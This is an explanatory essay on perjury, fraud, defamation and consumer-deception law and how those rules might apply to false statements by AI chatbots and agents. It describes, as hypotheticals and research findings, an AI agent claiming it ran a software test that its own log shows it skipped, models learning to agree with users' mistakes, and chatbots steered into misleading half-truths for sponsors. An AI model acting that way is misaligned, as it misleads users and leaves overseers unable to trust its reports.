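# Laws against false statements and their bearing on honesty duties for AI systems

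## The laws that punish falsehood, and how AI systems come to say false things

Laws against false statements punish particular untruths or make the speaker pay compensation for them. The best known cover perjury (lying under oath), fraud (deceiving someone out of money or property), defamation (damaging a person's reputation with a falsehood) and deceptive advertising. Some places also forbid certain lies about elections. Legislators and judges made these rules for human speakers and the firms that employ them. Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make false statements of fact too, so courts, regulators and scholars have had to ask which of the existing rules apply to them, and whether the law could go further and require an AI system to be truthful.

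The United States, England, Germany, Canada, Australia, the European Union and China all punish some falsehoods, but none has a law against lying in general. The best American illustration is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which FindLaw reproduces. In 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a new board member of a California water district, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor, which he had never received. A federal statute, the Stolen Valor Act, made that false claim a crime in any setting and before any audience. The Supreme Court struck the statute down on free-speech grounds.

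Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result for different reasons, reviewed the laws that punish falsehood and concluded that few, if any, forbid lying without limitation. Fraud typically requires a victim who relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Perjury requires an oath and a material falsehood, meaning one that could have influenced the decision of the body hearing it. Lying to a federal official is likewise a crime only if the lie is material. Trademark law usually requires that customers are likely to be confused. Justice Samuel Alito would have upheld the Stolen Valor Act, but even he defended it as a narrow law, confined to knowing lies about hard facts within the speaker's own knowledge. In *USA v. Xavier Alvarez* (2010), the Ninth Circuit had reasoned that if Congress could punish Alvarez's lie just because it was false, it could also punish people who misstate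 their weight on a dating site or tell their mothers that they don't smoke.

The law mainly targets falsehood in settings where somebody must act on a statement and cannot easily check it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018), federal law punishes false information given to courts, Congress and agencies because those bodies need the truth to make informed decisions. Elsewhere, liars mostly face only gossip and lost trust, which cost the state nothing and work fairly well among people who know one another. European law is similar. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) searched EU human-rights and technology law for duties to tell the truth and found only a few, which were often vague and mostly bound particular professions or state institutions rather than private firms.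 Laws against Holocaust denial in countries such as Austria and Germany come closest to an exception, since prosecutors need not prove that anyone was harmed, but they too are narrow, covering a single subject.

### Five regimes

The table covers five bodies of law, mainly in their American form, and the details vary by state and country. From lowest to highest, the standards of proof in the table are "more likely than not" (the ordinary civil standard), "clear and convincing evidence", and "beyond reasonable doubt" (the criminal standard).

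| Regime | What must be false | State of mind | Harm | Standard of proof | Who may sue or prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury | A material statement under oath or under penalty of perjury | The speaker did not believe it | None, beyond materiality | Beyond reasonable doubt | Public prosecutors |
| Fraud | A representation of material fact; a half-truth can count | Knowledge that it is false, or recklessness (scienter) | In a civil suit, reliance and actual loss; for the English crime, an intent to gain or to cause loss is enough | Civil: more likely than not, or clear and convincing evidence in many states. Criminal: beyond reasonable doubt | The person deceived; prosecutors |
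| Defamation | A statement of fact about an identifiable person, made to someone else | For public figures, knowledge or reckless disregard of falsity (actual malice); for private persons, usually at least negligence | Damage to reputation, which courts sometimes presume | More likely than not; clear and convincing evidence for actual malice | The person defamed; prosecutors in some US states and in countries such as Germany and Canada |
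| Consumer deception | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choice | None | None for a regulator to prove; private plaintiffs usually need a loss | More likely than not | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general; under some statutes, consumers or competitors |
| Election lies | Varies: a fact about a candidate, or about how and when to vote | Usually knowledge or recklessness | Usually none | Beyond reasonable doubt where the lie is a crime | Prosecutors; in some places election commissions or rival candidates |

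The third column matters most for machines. *Perjury* (2024), a chapter of the United States Code, sets a prison term of up to five years for a witness who wilfully states under oath a material matter "which he does not believe to be true". A companion section on false declarations in court gives the accused a defence if he believed each declaration when he made it. A court applying those words has to determine what the speaker believed. Consumer deception law depends instead on what a reasonable customer would have understood, which is the same whether a person or a program wrote the words. The election row is the least settled of the five. Breyer mentioned a Michigan statute, upheld by a state court, against campaign material that falsely claims a candidate is the incumbent, but laws of this type vary a great deal and courts often strike them down as unconstitutional.

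### Lies, mistakes, honesty and truthfulness

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made so that the hearer will believe it. Alvarez's claim to have a medal is an example. An honest mistake is a false statement by someone who believes it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites, readers who trusted a mushroom encyclopaedia fell gravely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked. The court held that the publisher was not liable. American courts have mostly refused to hold publishers liable for careless errors, though some allow a claim where the error concerns an objective fact that anyone could verify.

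*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes standards for AI systems, defines an honest speaker as one who says only what she believes. In one of its examples, a company spokesperson tells the public something that she believes but her colleagues know to be false. She is honest, but the public is still misinformed. A truthful speaker says only what is true, so she has to be right as well as sincere. An observer with poor eyesight may honestly call a plane a bird, but to be truthful she must call it a plane or admit that she can't tell.

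The definitions have a simple logical form. For every statement S:

- honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

An honest speaker with no false beliefs is therefore truthful. The converse does not strictly hold, since a liar with muddled beliefs may tell the truth by accident, but Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest. A speaker who says nothing satisfies both definitions, as does one who tells half-truths, which are true as far as they go but mislead because of what they leave out.

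Truthfulness and honesty also require different evidence. We can check whether a speaker is truthful by comparing the statement with the world, but to check honesty we have to find out what the speaker believes. With an AI system that may be very hard, or the question may not even make sense. Evans and colleagues also warn that if training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, a system could earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Because it is unclear which AI systems have beliefs, they leave belief out of their definition of an AI "lie" and apply the word to falsehoods selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth. Perjury law and the ordinary meaning of "lie", by contrast, both depend on what the speaker believes.

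Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that current AI systems can say false things but cannot lie, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. He directs any complaint to the company that operates the system, since companies do have interests and may well know the truth. This second claim does not depend on the first, because the people who build and sell a program can know things whatever one thinks about the program's inner life, and courts have long experience in determining what people knew.

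### Where a model's false statements come from

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and estimates which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. To write an answer, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. Developers usually build some randomness into this choice, so the same question can produce different answers.

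The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts, describes how developers make such a model. In pre-training, they feed it an immense number of examples, largely from the internet, over weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, they refine the result, often by having people judge the answers and then rewarding the model for the kind people preferred. Finally, the developer or another company combines the model with a chat window, web search, filters and other software to make a product. The company that makes the model is called the provider, and the one that puts it to use with customers or the public is called the deployer. A retailer's customer-service chatbot, for example, may well run on another firm's model. A product that also gives the model tools, such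 as a browser, a memory and the means to run programs, is an agent, which can carry out tasks.

Nobody checks every sentence in the training text for accuracy. Language models are often right because reliable information appears frequently in that text, so Wachter and colleagues call them "incidental truth tellers." Their false statements can come from three sources, and the law has reason to treat each source differently.

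Hallucination is a familiar way AI systems come to say false things. The model produces a fluent falsehood though nobody has instructed it to deceive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When three popular chatbots were asked for the title of his dissertation, they gave three plausible titles, none of them correct.

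The explanation these researchers give, most of them from OpenAI, begins with an easier task than writing. Take a mixture of sentences, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort one kind from the other. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because it assigns each sentence a probability, so whatever makes the sorting hard will also make the writing go wrong. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

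where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous sentences, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually not much after pre-training. Birthdays are a bad case. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern allows anyone to work out a stranger's birthday, so the sorting is close to guesswork. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. All this holds even when the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain them, and models repeat those too: Evans and colleagues mention an early model, GPT-3, which would state that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

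Post-training removes some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the rest largely on the tests the industry uses to rank models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of a date can therefore expect a tenth of a point if it guesses and nothing if it answers "I don't know", so a developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests is training it to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic theory, in which Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. This is a weaker legal excuse than it sounds, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be useless. The rate of false statements differs between models and depends partly on how much guessing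 the developer tolerates.

Steering is different because the developer, or the deployer through its instructions, deliberately shapes the model's answers towards some objective, such as sales. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to pilot advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models. When the operator nudged the models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, most of them recommended it. In the follow-up tests, the most effective wording that a user could add to the request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

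An AI system can steer users without saying anything false. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that a sponsored comparison can favour the product that suits the user less well. Developers can also cause falsehoods without wanting them. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree with users' mistakes. Evans and colleagues warn that a system trained to win clicks might learn effective falsehoods without its developers noticing. In such cases the developers chose the objective deliberately, even if nobody planned the falsehoods, and this may matter for the state-of-mind column.

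A model can also contradict what it has recorded or what it represents internally as true. For example, an agent's report to its user may conflict with the log its software keeps of each command. Internal representations are harder to examine. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points to findings by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models can judge reasonably well how likely their answers to true-or-false and multiple-choice questions are to be right, and Kalai and colleagues cite work that finds signals of accuracy in a model's internal activity. Wachter and colleagues deny that language models have any internal conception of confidence, but that now looks too strong. Still, a signal that predicts error falls short of the disbelief that a perjury prosecutor must prove, and might be closer to a reason for doubt that the speaker ignored.

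The boundary with hallucination is also unclear. The model that gave three different birthdays made them up, but the inconsistency was evidence that it lacked the correct date, and researchers already use such inconsistency to detect hallucinations.

### Four test statements

Four invented statements make it possible to try each legal concept on the same facts.

In statement A, a chatbot tells a user that a named accountant has a conviction for theft, which the model has made up. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar real suit, alleging that Meta's model Llama falsely placed a man named Starbuck at the January 6 Capitol riot and that Meta refused to correct the record. The article argues that existing defamation law can deal with such claims, since it makes no difference whether an error comes from a human slip or from a carelessly designed machine. Statement A is clearly false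 and damaging to the accountant's reputation, but the state of mind behind it is harder to identify.

In Statement B, a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop's policy excludes. This is probably a hallucination too, but it concerns the deployer's own terms, and the customer may spend money because of it. If the shop rents its model from a provider, two companies helped produce the statement, though neither wrote it.

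In Statement C, a chatbot built by a lender answers a question about loans. Everything it says about the lender's own loan is true, but it leaves out that this loan is the most expensive on the market. The answer is a half-truth, probably caused by steering. By the definitions above, the chatbot is both honest and truthful, so a duty that covered only false statements would not cover this case. Consumer law might. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes a 2015 FTC policy that treats promotional messages as deceptive if they mislead consumers into thinking they are independent or impartial.

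In statement D, an AI agent tells its user that it ran a check, such as a software test before release, but its own log shows that it did not. Of the four statements, this comes closest to a lie, because the system had a record of the truth when it made the statement. It also fits the table worst, because the agent has sworn no oath and damaged nobody's reputation, and there may be no one with a claim unless the user relies on the report and suffers a loss as a result.

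## When the law counts a statement as false

Courts disagree about whether a half-truth counts as false, largely because they apply different laws. In perjury cases they look almost entirely at the literal meaning of the words. In defamation cases they ask what a reader would take the words to mean, and in securities cases they also ask what the speaker left out. The choice of test would settle many disputes about chatbots without a court having to decide the harder question of what a machine knows.

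### Literal truth in perjury

Samuel Bronston owned a film company that held 37 foreign bank accounts in 1962. When it later sought an arrangement with its creditors, he had to answer questions under oath about its assets. At a hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," Bronston replied. That was also true, but for nearly five years he had had a personal account in Geneva too, from which he drew more than $180,000. The lawyer moved on without discovering it.

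A jury convicted Bronston of perjury. An appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that deliberately giving half the truth instead of the answer the question called for can be a lie "by negative implication". In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. A witness commits perjury only by stating something he does not believe, and Bronston believed everything he stated. Congress had not made it a crime to state a truth that implies a falsehood. The justices accepted that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably have drawn the false implication, and that Bronston may well have intended it, but held that neither point was enough for perjury.

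The justices argued mainly that a witness faces a lawyer whose job is to notice evasions and ask again. One more question would have exposed the Geneva account. They also reasoned that nervous witnesses often misunderstand a question or read too much into it, and that honest people might be afraid to testify if jurors could convict them on a guess about what they meant to imply. The justices noted in passing that fraud is different because a fraudster usually "selects and arranges" his own statements, so the law goes further in punishing him for using true statements to create false impressions.

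Even the literal rule takes some account of context. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a man who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when a lawyer asks how many times he went in, answers "five". The Supreme Court doubted that this answer is even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question it purports to answer. "Five" fits the question and gives no hint that anything is missing, whereas Bronston's reply plainly did not fit, which should have alerted the lawyer. Oddly, this makes it safer for a witness with something to hide to change the subject than to understate a number.

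### False or merely misleading

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Thompson v. United States* (2025) raised a similar problem about a statement made outside court. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a Chicago bank in 2011, $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014, a total of $219,000. The bank failed, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over collecting its loans. The FDIC's loan servicer sent Thompson a bill for $269,120.58, including interest. He called to dispute the figure and said he thought he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that forbids knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. His defence was that he had borrowed $110,000, and had then borrowed more.

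The lower courts held that a misleading remark was enough. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, mostly because of the statute's wording. "False" means "not true", and a misleading statement can be true. A surgeon who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" may be telling the truth even if 99 of the earlier patients died. Congress has banned "false or misleading" statements in many other statutes, some of them in the same part of the criminal code, so it seemed to have left out "misleading" here deliberately. Eleven of the older provisions that Congress merged into this statute in 1948 banned false statements, and none of those eleven mentioned misleading ones. The word "any" did not help the government either, because, as Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, a law about "any Ford owner" does not cover all car owners.

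The justices sent Thompson's case back for the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find his remark false in context. His own lawyers conceded that context matters, agreeing that the same reply would have been false if someone had asked him, "Did you borrow $269,000?" Amy Howe noted on SCOTUSblog that the conviction could still stand, though Thompson had already served four months in prison.

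The main difficulty is deciding how much context to consider. Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate opinion, imagined a mother who finds only crumbs on a plate that had held 12 cookies and asks her daughter whether she ate them all. The girl, who ate all 12, answers, "I ate three." Her words are literally true, but in context she is claiming to have eaten only three, which is false. Irony can make a literally false statement true in context, as when a father says that his idle son "was a big help" with the leaves and his wife understands that he means the opposite. Alito concluded that there is no clear line between a statement that is false in context and one that is merely misleading. If he is right, the distinction that decided the case is hard to apply in practice, even though it is clear in principle.

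A student note with the same name as the case, *Thompson v. United States* (2026), supports the result but warns that lower courts may now read statements out of context and acquit people they should convict. The note's defence of the narrow reading relies partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. That is a strong reason where the penalty is prison. The note is less convincing when it suggests that a broad reading would criminalise accidental misstatements, since the statute applies only to people who act knowingly. The decision covers a single statute, but the law firm Baker Botts, in *When Is Misleading Not False?*, thinks it may affect prosecutions under several others.

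### Half-truths and silence in securities law

Rule 10b-5(b), the main American rule against securities fraud, contains the language that Thompson's statute lacked. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to make the "statements made" not misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the ban on omissions covers a company that says nothing.

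Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids in large terminals, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping organisation adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%. An investor, Moab, sued. A separate regulation requires companies to describe known trends that are likely to affect their income, and Moab argued that investors who know of this regulation will take silence to mean there is no such trend.

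The justices unanimously rejected the argument. They compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. The first child's silence is a pure omission, while the second child's statement is a half-truth. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, because it requires a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. A standard example of a half-truth in contract law is a seller who reveals that two new roads may run near his land but not that a third might cut through it. The Court did not decide whether any of Macquarie's statements were half-truths.

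Someone who describes a subject controls which facts the listener receives, and the listener usually can't tell what is missing. That is a good reason to punish the seller, but it does not apply to people who say nothing, and a general duty to volunteer every important fact would be hard to limit. Legislators who want disclosure can list the facts they require. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 does this for registration statements, the documents that companies file before offering securities to the public, and it lets investors sue when a required fact is missing. Moab objected that the Court's reading would reward companies for hiding things completely. The justices answered, correctly, that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator, can still punish breaches of its own disclosure rules, but this doesn't compensate investors as a successful suit would.

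### Substantial truth in defamation

Defamation law is more lenient about exact wording but stricter about meaning. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a profile of Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives. The journalist, Janet Malcolm, presented long passages as his own words, but several were not in the more than 40 hours of taped interviews. She said some of their conversations had not been recorded. For the appeal, the Court had to accept Masson's account and assume that she had altered the quotations knowingly or recklessly.

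Masson argued that a quotation is false if the writer knowingly changes anything beyond the grammar. The justices thought this would make journalism unworkable, because interviewers reconstruct speech from notes and have to make rambling talk intelligible. They instead applied the ordinary test of libel law, under which small inaccuracies do not matter if "the substance, the gist, the sting" of the charge is true. Under that test, a statement is false only if it would affect the reader's mind differently than the truth would.

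Two of the passages show how the test works. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he changed his middle name because "it sounded better". On tape he had said that he "just liked it" and talked about returning to his family's roots. The Court found that difference immaterial. Malcolm also quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", someone whom senior analysts enjoyed in private but would not take out in public. On tape he had said that he was much too junior for important analysts "to be caught dead with". The lower courts had thought the two meant much the same thing, but the Supreme Court held that a jury could find otherwise about this passage and four others. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found that some statements were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless enough to be liable.

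The argument for this test is that the law exists to compensate people for damage to their reputations, and that damage depends on what readers come to believe. The same reasoning can count against a speaker whose words are all correct. As the justices noted, even an exact quotation can distort the meaning out of context.

### Fact, opinion and sales talk

All these tests apply only to statements that can be true or false, and some utterances are neither. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that a man who deposited bad cheques had not made a false statement, because a cheque does not assert any fact.

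Opinions are harder to classify. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to exempt them from defamation law as a class. Saying "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" implies the same facts as saying "Jones is a liar." The test is whether a statement implies a fact that a plaintiff could prove false. Michael Milkovich was a high-school wrestling coach in Ohio whose team got into a fight at a match. According to FIRE's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co. et al*, a case summary from a free-speech group, he testified about the fight at an athletic association's hearing and again in a lawsuit that overturned the penalty on his team. A newspaper column then suggested that he had lied under oath, a charge that could be proved false. Annenberg Classroom's *Court Decides Opinion Not Always Protected* explains that loose, figurative or exaggerated language remains protected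 because it removes the impression that the writer is making a serious factual charge.

The decision in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* may have changed less than it seemed to. In an article on the case, Parker (2009, updated 2018) quotes two scholars who found that media lawyers replaced "opinion" with "rhetorical hyperbole" in their briefs, and that most courts reached the results they would have reached anyway.

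In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the federal government later sued over payments the company had received from drug makers. The Court said that a company could still be liable for a stated opinion in three ways. First, the company may not hold the opinion, in which case "we believe" is itself untrue. Second, the opinion may contain a false statement of fact, as when a manufacturer says it believes its televisions are the sharpest because of a patented technology that it doesn't have. Third, the company may mislead investors by leaving out something about the basis for its opinion, because "literal accuracy is not enough",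 a line that *Macquarie* repeats. For example, investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful may reasonably assume that it has consulted a lawyer, so the statement could mislead them if it has not.

The first of these routes is hard to apply to AI systems because it requires a belief that the words misreport. The third is easier. If a chatbot tells a user that it is confident in an answer, the user may well assume that the confidence has some basis, such as a source or a calculation. One can look for that basis without deciding whether the model believes anything.

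Advertisers are also allowed puffery, which means boasts too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to rely on. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. Nobody can measure "better pizza", and buyers know that every seller makes such claims. A claim that a pizza contains twice as much cheese as a rival's is not puffery, because anyone with a scale can check it. The exemption is reasonable for a slogan on a box, but it is less obvious that it should protect a chatbot that tells a customer "this is the best loan for you" after asking about her income and debts, because that sounds like advice based on her circumstances.

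### Who has to prove falsity

At common law, courts presumed that a defamatory statement was false unless the defendant proved it true. The U.S. Supreme Court restricted this rule in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), a case about *Philadelphia Inquirer* articles that linked the businessman Maurice Hepps to organised crime. The Court held, by five votes to four, that even a private person who sues a newspaper over a statement of public concern must prove that the statement is false. The majority acknowledged that some people with good claims would lose, because some charges are impossible to prove or disprove. They preferred this to newspapers withholding true stories for fear of being unable to prove them in court.

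English law still puts the burden of proof on the defendant, who must show under the Defamation Act 2013 that the meaning of the statement is substantially true. When the writer David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt in London for calling him a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence, she and her publisher had to prove the charge, so they hired historians to trace his claims back to the original documents. They won in 2000, after a long and expensive trial. Defenders of the English rule argue that it is fair because whoever makes a damaging charge should have grounds for it, and the victim may have no way to prove a negative.

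On the ordinary civil standard, the two rules differ by very little in theory. If P(false) is the probability that the statement is false, given all the evidence, then the person suing succeeds on this issue

- in the United States, if P(false) > 1/2
- in England, if P(false) ≥ 1/2

So the burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced. When there is hardly any evidence, a court has no basis for favoring either side, so the two countries would reach opposite results. In *Masson*, the Court observed that what makes a statement false does not depend on which side has the burden.

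### Statements A and C under these tests

Statement A, the invented claim that an accountant has a conviction for theft, is false under every test above. Substantial truth would protect the chatbot's provider only if the facts were close. If the accountant had a conviction for embezzlement, the sting would be much the same, but a conviction for speeding would not help the provider. Rewording the claim as "I think he was convicted of theft" would not help either, under *Milkovich*. Whether a general warning about errors can stop users from taking chatbot output as fact is a separate question that belongs with the law on whose statement the output is.

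The burden of proof would rarely matter for statement A, because courts keep records of convictions. It would matter if the model had written that the accountant's former partners suspected him of stealing, because no register could settle that. In England, the provider would have to prove that they suspected him, and would presumably fail if the model had made it up. In the United States, the accountant might have to prove that nobody had suspected him. He might not have to, because *Hepps* involved a newspaper and a matter of public concern, and the Court left open what happens when the defendant is not part of the media. An answer to one user about an obscure accountant is very different from the newspaper investigation of organised crime in that case.

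The tests give different results for Statement C, in which the lender's chatbot leaves out that its loan is the most expensive on the market. Under a literal rule the answer is not false, since everything in it is true. Under the other tests, the result depends largely on what the customer asked. If she asked only for the loan's interest rate and fees, the missing comparison looks like a pure omission, and lenders do not normally have to advertise their rivals' prices. If she asked whether the loan was cheap, and the chatbot replied that it had no arrangement fee and a fixed rate, the reply is close to that of the seller who mentions two roads out of three. It might even be false in context, by Alito's reasoning about the cookies, if it amounts to a "yes". Advertising law, which looks to the overall impression on customers, would probably cover it too.

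A literal rule would leave a system free to mislead through selection. Suppose a lender has 20 true things it could tell customers about the loan and tests which five sell the most loans. The winning answer may persuade nearly everyone that the loan is cheap, yet a regulator who checked it sentence by sentence would find no error. A chatbot could even choose a different five for each customer. Cross-examination, the safeguard that justified the literal rule in *Bronston*, is mostly missing here. A customer can ask follow-up questions, but she isn't trained to cross-examine and may not know there is anything to look for. The system also picks and orders the facts itself, and the Court treated fraud differently from perjury because the speaker in a fraud has that control.

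The broader rule is harder to apply, though, because every answer leaves out some facts and somebody has to decide which of them matter. That requires knowing what the customer asked, what she already knew and what she would infer. Two careful reviewers could quickly agree on whether the loan's interest rate was correct, but they could easily disagree about whether the answer as a whole made the loan sound cheap. Developers who can't predict how an answer will be judged may overload it with qualifications, or have the chatbot refuse to discuss prices at all, since pure silence is the safest course under a rule like the one in *Macquarie*. Customers would be worse off if either happened often.

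The case for the broader rule still seems stronger for sellers' chatbots, at least where the penalty is compensation or a fine. Lenity applies to criminal statutes, and fraud law has long covered half-truths. Legislators could also follow Section 11 and reduce the uncertainty by listing facts that a seller's chatbot must disclose when a customer asks about price. A developer can test for a listed fact as easily as for a wrong interest rate, but the list would cover only the omissions its drafters anticipated.

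## Knowledge, recklessness and carelessness in human speakers

Knowledge and recklessness depend on how likely the speaker actually thought it was that the statement was false, while negligence and strict liability do not. Judges don't use percentages, but a liar puts that chance near 100%, and a reckless speaker sees a serious chance and goes ahead anyway. For negligence, the speaker's own estimate hardly matters, because the court asks what a reasonable person would have concluded after taking proper care. Under strict liability the court asks neither question, so even a speaker who checked carefully and was still wrong can be liable.

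### Wilful falsehood

Criminal statutes set the most demanding standards for the speaker's state of mind. Under the general federal perjury statute, a prosecutor must show that the witness acted "willfully". For testimony in court, Congress later added a separate offence that requires only that the witness acted "knowingly", a standard the Congressional Research Service (2014) describes as less demanding.

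Section 1001 of the same criminal code covers lies to any branch of the federal government, even when the speaker is not under oath. It applies to people who "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement or hide a material fact by a trick. According to the Department of Justice's *Knowingly and Willfully*, an archived manual for prosecutors, the speaker must intend to deceive but need not intend to deprive anyone of anything. Someone who lies to a federal inspector out of embarrassment can therefore commit the crime. Mondaq's *DOJ Shifts Stance On False Statements Prosecutions* reports that the government later told the Supreme Court that prosecutors must also prove the speaker knew his conduct was unlawful.

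The main reason to punish only deliberate lies, which the justices gave in *Bronston*, is that honest people might otherwise be afraid to testify. The court-testimony statute even bars prosecution of a witness who admits the lie soon enough in the same proceeding, because correct testimony is worth more to the court than a conviction.

### Fraud and honest belief

In the leading English case on fraud, the directors of a tramway company told investors, in a prospectus issued in the 1880s, that the company had the right to use steam power. An Act of Parliament allowed steam, but only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. The directors thought this consent was a formality because the Board had seen their plans and raised no objection. The Board then refused consent except for some stretches of the line, the company failed, and a shareholder named Peek sued for deceit.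 The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for what they said.

The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889). Lord Herschell reviewed a century of cases and concluded that a speaker commits fraud only if he makes a false statement

1. knowing that it is false,
2. without believing that it is true, or
3. recklessly, not caring whether it is true or false.

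He thought the third case was an example of the second, because a person who doesn't care whether something is true can't really believe it. In all three cases, the speaker lacks an honest belief. This explains why a speaker who knows he has no idea whether his statement is true can be as guilty as a liar. Anyone who makes a statement for others to act on implies that he believes it, so if he has no such belief, he has misled them about his own mind. But a director who believes his statement because he was careless or absurdly gullible does not commit fraud.

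Motive is irrelevant to liability. A speaker who knowingly tells a falsehood to get someone to act on it commits fraud even if he wishes that person no harm. In *ECO3 Capital Ltd & Ors v Ludsin Overseas Ltd* (2013), an English case summarised by Maitland Chambers, the court held that "intention to deceive" means knowingly or recklessly making a false statement and intending the listener to act on it, and is not a further requirement.

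Lord Herschell reached his conclusion "with some reluctance". He thought that people who ask the public for money should perhaps have a legal duty to take care over what they say, but that Parliament should create it. In his view, judges would blur an important moral distinction if they called careless people fraudulent. Parliament created such a duty for prospectuses the following year. That seems better than widening the definition of fraud, which would have covered everyone, because a legislature can limit a duty of care to speakers who have the means to check.

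### Actual malice

In 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement that accused the police in Montgomery, Alabama, of mistreating civil-rights protesters. It wrongly said that the police had "ringed" a college campus, when they had only deployed near it, and that Martin Luther King had been arrested seven times, when he had been arrested four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel. Under Alabama law the newspaper had to prove that its statements were true in every detail, its honest belief was no defence, and the jury could presume that Sullivan had suffered harm. He won $500,000, a thousand times the state's maximum fine for criminal libel.

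The Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). It reasoned, as it later did in *Hepps*, that critics who must guarantee every fact will hold back true statements too, if only because of the cost of a trial. A public official must therefore prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not require ill will toward the plaintiff. The Court extended the rule to other public figures in 1967.

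*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) settled what "reckless" means here. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, went on television and read out a union member's sworn answers, which falsely implied that a deputy sheriff named Thompson had taken money from a union boss. St. Amant had no personal knowledge of the matter and hadn't checked with the union office. The Court held that this did not prove recklessness. Thompson had to show that St. Amant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the charge, and it didn't matter whether a prudent person would have investigated first.

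The majority admitted that the rule might seem to put "a premium on ignorance" by rewarding people for not asking, but thought that even a standard of ordinary care would lead people to censor themselves about public affairs. Justice Abe Fortas dissented. He would have protected St. Amant's mistake only if St. Amant had first made a good-faith check. Fortas's rule would have burdened a candidate little in this case, but a small newspaper facing a rich official might find it hard to predict how much checking a jury would think sufficient.

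Recklessness has slightly different meanings in fraud and defamation. Under the English fraud case *Derry v Peek*, a speaker is reckless if he knew he didn't know whether his statement was true. Under the American defamation case *St. Amant*, he must have thought the statement was probably false, or at least seriously doubted it. A person who repeats a rumour without considering whether it is true may therefore be reckless under *Derry v Peek* but not under *St. Amant*.

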